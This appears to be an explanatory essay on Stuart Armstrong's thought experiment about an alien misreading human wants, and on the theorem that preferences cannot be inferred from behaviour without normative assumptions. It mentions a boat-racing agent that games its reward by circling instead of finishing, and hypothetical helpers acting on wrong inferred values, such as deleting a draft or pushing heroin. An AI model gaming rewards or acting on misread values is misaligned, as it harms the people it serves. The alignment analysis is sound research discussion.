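# Armstrong's unlearnable alien theory of mind and whether values can be identified from behaviour

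## Working out what someone wants from what they do

Stuart Armstrong's *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* (2022) uses a story to argue that an intelligent alien could study humans carefully, and even talk with them, and still be wrong about what they want, because any account of what they want rests on assumptions that observation cannot supply. This matters for AI because one long-standing proposal for making AI systems serve human values is to have them learn those values by watching people, which would put the systems in the alien's position.

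"Theory of mind" means the ability to tell what another agent wants, believes and gets wrong. People use it on one another constantly and mostly agree on the results. If a man opens the fridge, finds no milk and swears, most people would conclude that he wanted milk and thought there was some. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete description of someone's behaviour does not determine their preferences unless the observer assumes something about how rational they are. The proof leaves open whether a few obvious assumptions are enough or the observer needs many detailed ones, which is the subject of Armstrong's story.

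### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists faced this problem first. In the 1930s and 1940s, Paul Samuelson developed the idea of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they prefer. On this view, if a woman takes blueberries when she could have had huckleberries, she likes blueberries better, and anyone choosing for her should pick blueberries. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, say the traditional version rests on a "maintained hypothesis of 100 percent rationality". Economists know that this hypothesis is often false. *How are preferences revealed* distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when people choose passively, face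 a complicated decision, have little experience of it, hear from marketers, or weigh the present against the future.

In artificial intelligence, the corresponding method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The rule is easy to write for chess: one for a win, minus one for a loss and zero for a draw. It is much harder to write for scrambling an egg, and a careless rule can reward the wrong behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game in which the trained agent never finished the course, because it scored higher by crashing round in circles. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with examples of someone performing a task and searches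 for a reward function that would account for them.

Inverse reinforcement learning can work very well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and the quality of the recommended routes rose by 16 to 24 percent. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that in their standard forms the two are the same model.

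Both need a bridge from wants to actions, and the usual bridge is rationality. Strict rationality is too brittle for real data, since a single slip would refute any sensible guess about what the person wants. Researchers therefore tend to assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: the agent makes random errors, but picks better actions more often. In symbols,

P(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)),

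where P(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. If one of two actions is worth one unit more than the other, the agent takes it about 73 percent of the time; if it is worth three units more, about 95 percent. The inference runs this backwards. The logarithm of the ratio between two frequencies gives the difference in value, so whatever people do more often comes out as what they value more.

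### A missed deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example of behaviour that a program would misread if it assumed noisy rationality. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Any colleague would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The program could attribute the missed deadline only to what the student wants or to a random mistake, and random mistakes don't explain a student who does this with every paper.

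In a hypothetical case, if each paper is one choice between a schedule that meets the deadline and one that misses it, and the student misses eight deadlines in ten, the formula assigns missing the deadline a value ln 4, or about 1.4 units, higher than meeting it. Ten more years of papers would only increase the program's confidence in this wrong answer.

Assuming that the student makes random errors doesn't show which way the student erred. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming a specific bias doesn't help either if it is the wrong one. Shah and colleagues imagine a program that explains the student's behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, a disproportionate weight on rewards that are close at hand. The program might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and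 an assistant acting on that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann have a vocabulary that keeps the pieces apart. A policy, written π, is a full description of what the agent does in every situation. The reward function, R, stands for what the agent wants. Between the two comes the planner, p, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. All of the agent's good sense belongs to the planner, and so do the biases, the forgetfulness and the false beliefs. The three fit together as

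p(R) = π.

An observer who watches long enough can learn the policy π, but then has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. This is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that they multiply to twelve. A planner-reward pair is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. In the student's case, a missed deadline can result from a planner that underestimates writing time and a wish to finish on time, or from a planner that overestimates writing time and a wish to be late.

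Most people would accept the first of these as a fair account of what the student wants and where the student goes wrong, so it is the intended pair. They reach it by relying on something like "students who set out to meet a deadline generally want to meet it". Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a want or a mistake that cannot be learned from observation alone. Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, and a strong one, because it treats every regular pattern in behaviour as a want.

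### Three kinds of ambiguity

Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the agent is fully rational. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because the units of reward are arbitrary. Doubling every number in a reward function, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the agent's order of preference, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

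Too few observed situations cause a more serious ambiguity. A driver who takes the shortest road to work, when it is also the prettiest, might care about time or about scenery. Watch the same driver in a town where the short road is ugly, and the answer appears. The formal version is less obvious. Let h be any function that gives each situation a number, and change the reward as follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s).

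Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over possible next situations, and β, a number between zero and one, is the weight on the next period's reward. Over a whole course of action, the extra terms cancel on average, leaving only −h of the starting point. The total reward for every course of action changes by the same amount, so the agent behaves exactly as before. In a new environment, where the same actions lead to different situations, the terms no longer cancel and the two reward functions predict different behaviour.

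When the planner is known, though, this ambiguity is limited. Kang restates a theorem that, for a noisily rational agent with a known β in a known environment, two reward functions give the same policy only when they differ in exactly this way. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that watching an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics removes the ambiguity, determining the reward function up to a harmless added constant.

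When no second environment is available, economists often assume a value for the reward of one action in each situation. Kang regards this as a normalisation that does not restrict the range of possible preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits past behaviour perfectly and can make predictions about new circumstances wrong. Their warning carries more weight, since people mostly want a reward function for use in new circumstances.

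Armstrong is concerned with the ambiguity created by unknown irrationality, which more observation does not resolve. He and Mindermann imagine an observer who knows the environment completely and knows the agent's full policy in every situation. This observer already predicts each action correctly and would learn nothing more by watching, but still cannot determine p or R.

In practice, a longer record does seem to help. A student who also misjudges how long cooking and packing take seems to be someone who underestimates. But this inference requires another assumption about the planner, that the student plans desk work and cooking in the same way. Real people also learn as they go, which makes the inference harder, whereas the earlier work that *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reviews treats a person's policy as fixed.

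*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when an agent does not decide in the way the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the agent's own. The output may not reveal this mismatch. Rawat and Rust surveyed both economics and machine learning and found relatively little work on agents of limited rationality.

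### Earlier statements of the problem

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that statements about what is the case never yield a conclusion about what ought to be without some further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of this. Their result involves an "ought" even though what a student wants is a fact about the student and not a moral matter. To say that the student made a mistake is to say that the student should, by their own standards, have done something else.

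Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), who came to the problem from economics, begin *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* by showing that economists need untestable assumptions even if everyone is fully rational. For example, a woman might be happiest if a painful death came to her with no alternative, yet prefer cake whenever she has a choice. She would pick cake every time, but her choices could never refute the claim about the painful death, because it only applies when she has no choice. We have to rely on common sense to reject that claim.

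The rest of their chapter is more hopeful. After six heads in a row, a gambler accepts worse odds in order to bet on tails, and after six tails she does the same for heads. If we assume that how much she likes money does not depend on how a coin lands, her bets reveal a false belief, the gambler's fallacy. Knowing this helps us interpret her other choices. If she would rather receive blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads after six heads, and the reverse after six tails, she prefers blueberries, because she wants them on the side she thinks is due. An economist who insisted that she was rational and simply enjoyed betting on a change could not tell from these choices which berries she prefers.

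Kőszegi and Rabin concede that the same mistake can have several explanations. For example, a pregnant woman wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. Her later choice serves her better if she had failed to imagine the pain, whereas her earlier choice does if her self-control failed. The two theories fit the same behaviour but imply opposite policies. Kőszegi and Rabin expect economists to choose between them using their other predictions, as they would with any rival theories. That seems right so long as everyone agrees on which theories are worth considering.

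Another option is to ask people. In the laboratory experiment in Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes*, subjects reported which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and could then reconsider lottery choices that broke those axioms. Many revised their choices to satisfy the axioms. The design treats people's reconsidered judgments as more authoritative than their initial ones. This is reasonable, but it is still a normative assumption.

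Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, simplified the problem further in a 2015 post. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered the general case entirely unsolved. He argued that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. Doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of the behaviour to discard, which is possible only with a model of the person's mistakes. Machine learning ordinarily treats a more accurate model as a better one, but that standard doesn't help here, because an accurate model reproduces the person's errors along with everything else.

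He also allowed that the question might have no well-defined answer. The most likely principled answer to "what is the human brain optimizing?" is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean when they ask what someone wants. But he granted that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. His doubts were about tasks like designing a city or running a company. Coin flips and berries are narrow domains too, which partly explains why Kőszegi and Rabin could be more hopeful.

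## The thought experiment of an alien who studies humans

Armstrong's story grew out of a disagreement with Rohin Shah, the machine-learning researcher who led the study with the missed deadline. Armstrong had argued that a powerful AI would be safe only if it knew human values almost completely and could extend them to situations people have not yet thought about. Shah thought it could be safe with much less knowledge. If the AI meant to help, it could lay out the options and their consequences and ask people what they preferred. Where the answer depended on the wording of the question, it could ask people how they wanted to be asked.

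Armstrong replied that asking good questions already requires knowing a lot about people. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it matters greatly if a cat is stuck between the machine and the wall. Shah answered that one human, Alice, can help another, Bob, without knowing everything Bob would want on reflection. Shah saw no reason why an intelligent AI couldn't do the same. He thought Alice could even help an alien from another planet. She would make mistakes, but presumably not catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very odd values, such as believing that speaking one particular word would be the worst thing that could happen.

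Armstrong didn't think Alice could help an alien who was different enough from humans. She would need an alien theory of mind, and without it she would only be projecting human assumptions onto what the alien said and did. Shah agreed that she would need one, and said that she should learn it first and be very cautious until she had. But even given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, he found it surprising that a very intelligent Alice might be unable to learn it.

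Armstrong's answer, in his 2022 post, is a hypothesis with a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, Alice could never learn an alien theory of mind, even with unlimited time and perfect rationality. In the weak version, a clever and motivated Alice with plenty of data could not learn it in a reasonable time. Missing a few unimportant details would do no harm in either case, so the important question is how hard it is to learn enough. That also depends on whether Alice can only watch the aliens or can talk with them and let them correct her.

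The post defends the practical difficulty, since Armstrong takes the theorem to have settled what is impossible in principle.

### How aAlice goes wrong

Armstrong imagines an alien Alice, whom he calls aAlice, who comes to study humans. He reverses the roles because we have no alien civilisation to study, and if we did, we might think we understood it when we didn't. Human readers already have a fair idea of the right answer about humans, so they can see where aAlice departs from it.

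aAlice soon notices that people say different things in public and in private, and different things when they are upset and when they are calm. She has to decide which statements to believe. Among her own kind, people mostly mean what they say in public, under strong emotion, so she concludes that humans do too, and that calm, private talk is inauthentic.

She finds plenty of support for this. Some people write calmly about how authentic strong emotion is, and she takes this as a true admission made despite their calm, irrational state. People also praise the powerful in public and mock them behind their backs. Since the same people go out of their way to serve the powerful, aAlice applies revealed preference and concludes that they mean the praise and that the mockery must have some other purpose, perhaps social bonding.

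If someone points out that public, emotional speech is full of contradictions, she agrees and says she is working on several theories to explain them. Calm, private speech is also contradictory, and under her theories its contradictions are harder to explain.

Suppose an accountant applauds her manager at the office party and tells her husband that evening that the manager is a fool. Most people would say that she wants to keep her job and thinks little of the manager. aAlice would say that the accountant admires him, and insults him at home because laughing at someone together brings a couple closer. These are two planner-reward pairs for one policy, and both predict that she will applaud again next year. But they differ on what would count as doing her a favour, so aAlice might try to help her by arranging for her to work beside the manager every day.

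### Why correction fails

If aAlice only observes, she has little chance of finding her mistake. People do most of their serious thinking about what they want when they are calm and in private, and she ignores what they say then.

Most people would first try to correct aAlice by taking her aside and explaining, but she would give the explanation no weight because it is calm and private. She might politely agree and then carry on as before, because she believes that calm agreement is a human courtesy that commits nobody to anything. Out of consideration, she would save her real conclusions for emotional public occasions.

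It could take people a long time to notice, because they would have to interpret her too and could face the same problem she has with them. An aAlice who is kind and believes what people shout in public might behave just like one who is whimsical and believes what they say quietly at home.

If they do work it out and decide to correct Alice in the way she trusts, with passionate public speeches, other people will be making passionate public speeches that contradict theirs, and she has no reason to prefer theirs. She has some reason to discount theirs, since people who have calmly planned an outburst tend to sound odd. She knows her rule about public and private speech is only approximate, so she can refine it by setting these odd speeches aside.

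The explanations would also be poor at first. Armstrong mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find effortless are often the hardest to reproduce in a machine. Reading other people is one such ability. People notice much of what they know about their own minds and customs only when they meet someone who lacks that knowledge, so their first attempts to explain it to aAlice would leave out a great deal and get some of it wrong.

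aAlice therefore adds a clause to her theory: when people express their calm opinions in an emotional public way, the result is as inauthentic as the calm opinions themselves. Armstrong points out in a footnote that this clause is true. A staged outburst really is about as authentic as the calm opinion behind it. But aAlice already believes, wrongly, that calm opinions are inauthentic, and from the two beliefs together it follows that staged outbursts are inauthentic as well. Before she learned the true clause, a staged speech might have changed her mind. Now it can't.

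Armstrong compares this with anthropology. Anthropologists often use participant observation, living within a culture and joining in its life, because asking its members questions is not enough. Someone who doesn't yet understand the culture can't tell what people are likely to be honest about, or in which settings, and may not even know what their words mean. Armstrong thinks anthropologists gain this understanding mostly by using their own theory of mind while they take part. That works because the anthropologist and her hosts are both human. aAlice could move into a village too, but she would still be using the theory of mind that misled her.

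### Objections and replies

Some readers doubted that aAlice is wrong. One commenter wrote that calm speech was not closer to their own values, and that people sometimes use emotional excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back. Another suggested replacing "authentic" with "impactful". Emotional public speech does have larger effects, so aAlice may have noticed something real and misnamed it. Armstrong concedes that the truth is much more nuanced than his rule. The argument requires only that aAlice's rule would badly mislead her about many people, which the example of the accountant is enough to show.

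A commenter proposed giving less weight to talk, because people deceive themselves about what they want, and learning an alien's preferences by trading with it instead. If trade is impossible, an observer could watch how the aliens use energy, which is scarce for everyone, whether they hunt for it or build solar farms. An alien watching humans would notice that they exchange money for energy and many other things, and could start from those exchanges to model what humans value.

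Armstrong answered that this needs a very good model of human irrationality. A sufficiently clever alien would see chances to profit everywhere, such as by buying goods cheaply in one place and selling them for more in another. People don't take most of these chances, so the alien might conclude that they don't want to be rich.

One commenter proposed testing this by pointing out one of the opportunities to the person. If the person then takes it, they probably hadn't noticed it before. The commenter admitted that it is often hard to know what someone has noticed. A person might have seen the chance years ago and forgotten it, or lacked the knowledge to use it. Still, the commenter thought any sensible model of an agent would include what the agent knows. Ants like sugar, but nobody is puzzled when ants ten miles away don't head for a spill on the kitchen counter, because they don't know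 it is there. Armstrong agreed that such a model was necessary but doubted that it was feasible, since the alien would have to distinguish not knowing from not caring, and both from being unable to plan far enough ahead.

Another suggestion was to accept what the behaviour seems to show, which is that most people may care more about fitting in than about being rich. Armstrong replied that people miss easy chances to fit in, too, and that a superintelligent conformist would be far better at it than any human. He is right that changing the goal does not remove the need for an account of mistakes. But trade gives aAlice better evidence than speeches, because a person who gives up something valuable to get something else shows more about what they want than a person who merely praises it, provided they understood the bargain.

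Other commenters wanted Alice to check what people say against the facts. She could find a fact that people have a motive to lie about and see whether their public or their private statements are more often true. If a man declares in public that he has paid his taxes and admits at home that he hasn't, the tax records will show which statement is true. Someone replied that the experimental psychologists who design such tests begin with roughly the same theory of mind as everyone else, which includes, for instance, knowing what people tend to hide.

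The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the test useless. aAlice is supposed to be a meticulous experimenter, so after a few hundred cases like the tax records she should doubt that private speech is worthless. But the test can't show whether the accountant admires the manager, because there is no record of his admiration to check. To extend the result from taxes to admiration, aAlice has to assume that people who are truthful in private about facts are also truthful in private about feelings. Most humans would accept this at once, but she might not if it is false of her own species.

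Her confidence also surprised a commenter, who would have expected an alien in her position to be too uncertain to act. The answer was that she may not be overconfident in the ordinary sense. She might predict what people will do better than they can themselves, and she would then have good reason to trust her theory as a theory of behaviour. She would need to doubt her view of which parts of the behaviour express a want, which her predictions don't test. Shah's advice to be cautious until the learning is done would limit the damage while aAlice was learning, but she could not tell from good predictions when she had finished.

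A commenter with AI in mind asked why the problem would ever come up in practice. In the commenter's view, everyone agrees that a machine can't learn what is good from observation alone, so its designers have to give it some labelled examples of good and bad outcomes. The machine would presumably also learn from those examples whether to trust its supervisor's calm statements or the emotional ones. If the designers instead gave it a fixed template of a noisily rational agent and told it to find the best fit, the commenter would blame the template for the problem.

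Armstrong also thinks that labels are needed, such as "this person is happy" or "this person failed to get what they wanted". He and the objector differ over how much labelling it would take, which is a question for experiments with learners that are given such labels. The objection does show one way in which aAlice is unlike an AI. People can only talk to aAlice, and she decides whether to believe them, whereas an AI's designers can build in the rule that it treats labels as labels, so they don't have to persuade it first. They still have to hope that it extends the labels to new cases as they would.

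The last objection comes from a commenter in a separate discussion of the theorem. The commenter accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds might be impossible to interpret, but pointed out that a real alien would come from our universe, so we could use what we know about how it probably evolved and anything it seemed to say about its values. Humans, for example, say things like "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now instead of watching television", and an observer could apparently learn directly from this what the speaker wants and what is a mistake.

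Armstrong replied that a statement like this is one more piece of behaviour. The observer still has to decide whether the speaker means it, and aAlice gets that decision wrong. Evolution is more useful, since it makes some wants, such as food and safety, much more likely than others. It doesn't obviously help with the manager, because a social animal could gain either from sincerely admiring its leaders or from flattering leaders it despises.

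### Charity towards strangers

Philosophers set similar problems decades earlier, though Armstrong's post does not cite them. In 1960 W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. To test it he must ask questions, so he also has to guess which local word means yes. Quine held that two incompatible translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say. Donald Davidson relied on the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that the people she interprets are mostly right. Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, stresses that on Davidson's view the principle is not optional. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, desires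 and means. Lewis's version of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what the interpreter thinks he ought to, with allowances for the life he has led. This is a normative assumption, because no record of Karl's movements could establish what he ought to desire.

aAlice is already being charitable. She assumes that humans are sincere on the occasions when, in her opinion, sensible beings are sincere. Lewis anticipated the complaint that charity rests on the interpreter's own opinions, and asked whether she should go by opinions she doesn't hold. Between humans that is a good answer. His more careful version of charity supposes that Karl and his interpreter share some underlying set of basic values, and that their desires differ mainly because their beliefs do. His other principles are also meant to be platitudes, things that everybody knows about persons. aAlice has her own platitudes,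 and one of them is that people mean what they shout.

Lewis did not expect two very different interpretations to satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved to him that this could happen, he would conclude that there were constraints still to find. Armstrong could accept this and ask where aAlice would find them.

Davidson's position looks like a more direct threat to the story, but aAlice never draws the conclusion he objected to. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that an interpreter could never be entitled to conclude that other people think in a radically different way from her. aAlice agrees with the humans about rabbits, the weather and who is powerful. She is wrong about which remarks people mean, and she could make that mistake while agreeing with them about almost everything else.

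### How far the story goes

Armstrong says he isn't sure whether the problem is solvable. On the optimistic view, a few key assumptions plus a great deal of observation and anthropology would be enough. He offers aAlice as a warning that two species might need much stronger assumptions than they expect. The story gives a coherent account of how this could happen, in which a careful observer can hold a wrong theory that fits most of what she sees, and honest attempts to correct her can make her theory worse.

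The thought experiment doesn't show how likely this is. One commenter offered humpback whales as evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis, since decades of study have not revealed what their songs mean. But no one knows how much meaning there is to find, and whales can't answer questions. Another commenter thought "unlearnable" was too absolute, because people read their best friends fairly well and strangers from another culture or generation less well. On this view, it is more useful to ask which predictions aAlice needs and how good they have to be.

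The story also does not show that the error is unavoidable. aAlice might have avoided it by considering several theories and checking private statements against the tax records. Armstrong also chose the habits of her species so that her first guess would be wrong. If her people had kept their real opinions for quiet conversation, she would have trusted the right statements from the beginning, with no better evidence for doing so.

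## What is proved about behaviour, simplicity and preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. For any reward function R and any policy π, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

That planner describes a person who would do the same things whatever she wanted. This is hard to believe of anyone, but observation can't rule it out, because an observer sees only what someone does with the wants she has, not what she would do if she wanted something else.

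### Coffee in the morning and tea in the evening

Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning and tea every evening, and could have either drink at both times. A friend who knows her well says she prefers tea at any hour and drinks coffee in the morning out of habit. The intended pair of planner and reward function follows the friend's account. The reward function gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. The planner picks coffee in the morning whatever the rewards are, and in the evening it picks the drink with the higher reward.

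Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, which anyone can build from a policy without understanding it:

- The reward is zero for everything, and an "indifferent" planner follows the policy anyway. The woman wants nothing and drinks what she drinks.
- The reward is 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and a "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She wants exactly what she gets.
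- The reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and an "anti-greedy" planner takes the action with the lowest reward. She wants tea in the morning and coffee in the evening, and gets it wrong every time.

All four pairs predict coffee tomorrow morning and tea tomorrow evening, but they differ once somebody else chooses the drinks. If a helper chooses one drink for the morning and one for the evening, and the friend is right about the woman, the most reward she can get is 2 units a day, from two cups of tea. The helper's regret is the amount by which her reward falls short of that maximum.

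| What the helper believes | Morning and evening drinks | Her reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers tea and takes coffee by habit | Tea, tea | 2 | 0 |
| She wants nothing | Any | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| She wants whatever she does | Coffee, tea | 1 | 1 |
| She wants the opposite of whatever she does | Tea, coffee | 1 | 1 |

This example involves little harm, but others are more serious. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by Armstrong, imagined an AI that treats not taking heroin as a mistake. People who try heroin behave as if they want it, so the AI could conclude that everyone wants it and that most people irrationally hold back. With a suitable model of human irrationality, this theory fits people's behaviour as well as the theory that coffee drinkers would rather drink less coffee.

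A small error in a system's values can also cause a large regret. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take Armstrong and Mindermann's result as established and ask what happens when a powerful system pursues values slightly different from ours. In their example, a system controls two railway switches with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. A system that agrees with people about the first three but values the collision at 1 will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that such a disastrous value function exists whenever the system may be wrong about even one outcome, provided that the number of outcomes is finite, people consider none of them perfect, and people don't value them all equally. The proof does not show how often a real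 learner would learn one.

### The best a cautious helper can do

A helper who admits not knowing what the woman wants might try to limit the worst-case damage. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on how well this can work, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply that result to preferences.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. If R gives rewards between 0 and 1, then 1 − R does too, and it reverses every preference. Suppose that over t steps the helper's plan earns G under R, while the best possible plan earns M and the worst earns m. Under the mirror image, the helper's plan earns t − G and the best possible plan earns t − m. The helper's regret is therefore M − G under R and G − m under the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of it. Choosing the R with the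 largest gap between M and m gives

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R),

where π is the helper's policy and Reg is its regret. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst that any policy could incur. In the example the worst is 2 a day. If the helper tosses a coin for each drink, the expected regret is at most 1 whatever the woman likes, and no plan guarantees less.

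Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, a machine whose reward signal may be wrong. They called their result unsurprising, because a machine that allows for every possible distortion has no reason to connect the signal with the true reward. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS paper thought that transferring the theorem to preferences had taken little work, and advised them to emphasise their results on simplicity instead. I think both versions show only what a helper can't rule out if it assumes nothing, and a helper that assumes a little may do much better.

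*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows what an observer can infer by assuming that a person learns from experience, so that her average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find her best action in each situation by guessing that it is whatever she did there last time. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of her reward function, such as how much she would mind the drinks she turns down. The assumption also settles the friend's claim without testing it, because if the woman's regret shrinks to zero, she drinks coffee in the morning because she wants it, not out of habit.

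### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest theory that fits the facts, helps less here than one would expect.

They measure simplicity by description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity. An object's description length, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can produce a million nines, but a million random digits almost certainly need a program about as long as the digits themselves. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses the standard simplicity prior based on this measure, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the probability.

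Description length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two, but that constant can be enormous. A language could even use the single character "0" to stand for the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations are short to write. These include running a planner on a reward function to get a policy, wrapping a policy up as an indifferent planner, and negation. Formally, a language is c-reasonable if converting any planner-reward pair into one of its degenerate counterparts, or into its negative, adds at most c bits.

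The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest. We can build one from the shortest pair that fits the woman's behaviour. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives her policy, which we then turn into an indifferent planner with zero reward. The result is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair. The same bound holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

The other result is about the intended pair and its negative. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The negative of the friend's account is that the woman dislikes tea, takes coffee in the morning out of habit, and in the evening chooses the drink she likes less. A helper who believed this would serve coffee twice a day, for a regret of 2, the worst possible. Negating twice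 restores the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other, and their starting odds must satisfy

2^(−c) ≤ P(p, R) / P(−p, −R) ≤ 2^c.

Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what happens. These two always assign the same probabilities, so no evidence can change the odds between them.

How much this matters depends on c. If c is 3, the odds between the pairs are at most 8 to 1, but if c is 100, they could be as high as 10^30 to 1, and simplicity might be enough to separate the pairs. The NeurIPS reviewer complained that the submitted paper put no upper bound on its corresponding constant, and the published version still relies on intuition to judge what is "reasonable". For the negative pair, though, c should be small, because the only changes in the example are from "likes" to "dislikes" and from "the drink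 with the higher reward" to "the drink with the lower reward".

The same ambiguity appears in other formal work. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a measure of how strongly a policy is directed at a given goal, and the worst possible policy for that goal can score as highly as the best. The paper mentions a correction that makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than random. This is sensible, but using it to infer what someone wants requires assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want. It also wouldn't help with the woman, because she drinks tea exactly half the time, as she would if she chose by tossing a coin.

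Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Penalising slow programs would count against the greedy planner, which has to work out the woman's choice once for every drink on offer, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the length of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because each degenerate pair has one half that is almost empty. Requiring the two halves to be about equally long would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can mix these pairs, using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

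### The conjecture about the intended pair

These results don't establish how long the intended pair is. If it is much longer than the degenerate pairs, a simplicity prior will almost rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is, but they call this a conjecture and say their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. The example of the woman and her two drinks can't test the conjecture, because her habit and her taste each take only a few words to describe, while the conjecture concerns a whole human life.

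One argument is that human biases are intricate. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods when they had just been thinking about those digits. An account of someone's wants and mistakes has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of what we call reasonable depends on who is judging. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree, sometimes with their own earlier answers, about which choices are rational. A reasonable pair would then contain information about the judge as well as the person judged. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

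### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor in physics. Physicists also explain the history of the universe with a pair, the initial conditions and the laws of nature. In a degenerate pair, the initial conditions could be an empty void and the laws a list of everything that happens afterwards, or the initial conditions could contain all of history and the laws do nothing. Neither pair need be much longer than the shortest one, yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics.

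Armstrong gives one answer to this in his post on preference uncertainty. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but that doesn't matter, because both are equally good for making predictions. Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict the same behaviour, but an AI that acts on the wrong one could do great harm.

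Kokotajlo thought that physics has the same problem, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether missiles would have flown if someone had posted the launch codes on the internet. If the laws are just a list of events, the answer is that everything would have gone on as before. A commenter pointed out a difference between the two cases that seems to me better. A law of nature turns one state of the world into the next, so a single history contains countless examples of the law working on different inputs. A planner turns a whole reward function into a whole policy, so each person provides only one example, and we can't rerun that person with different preferences to get another.

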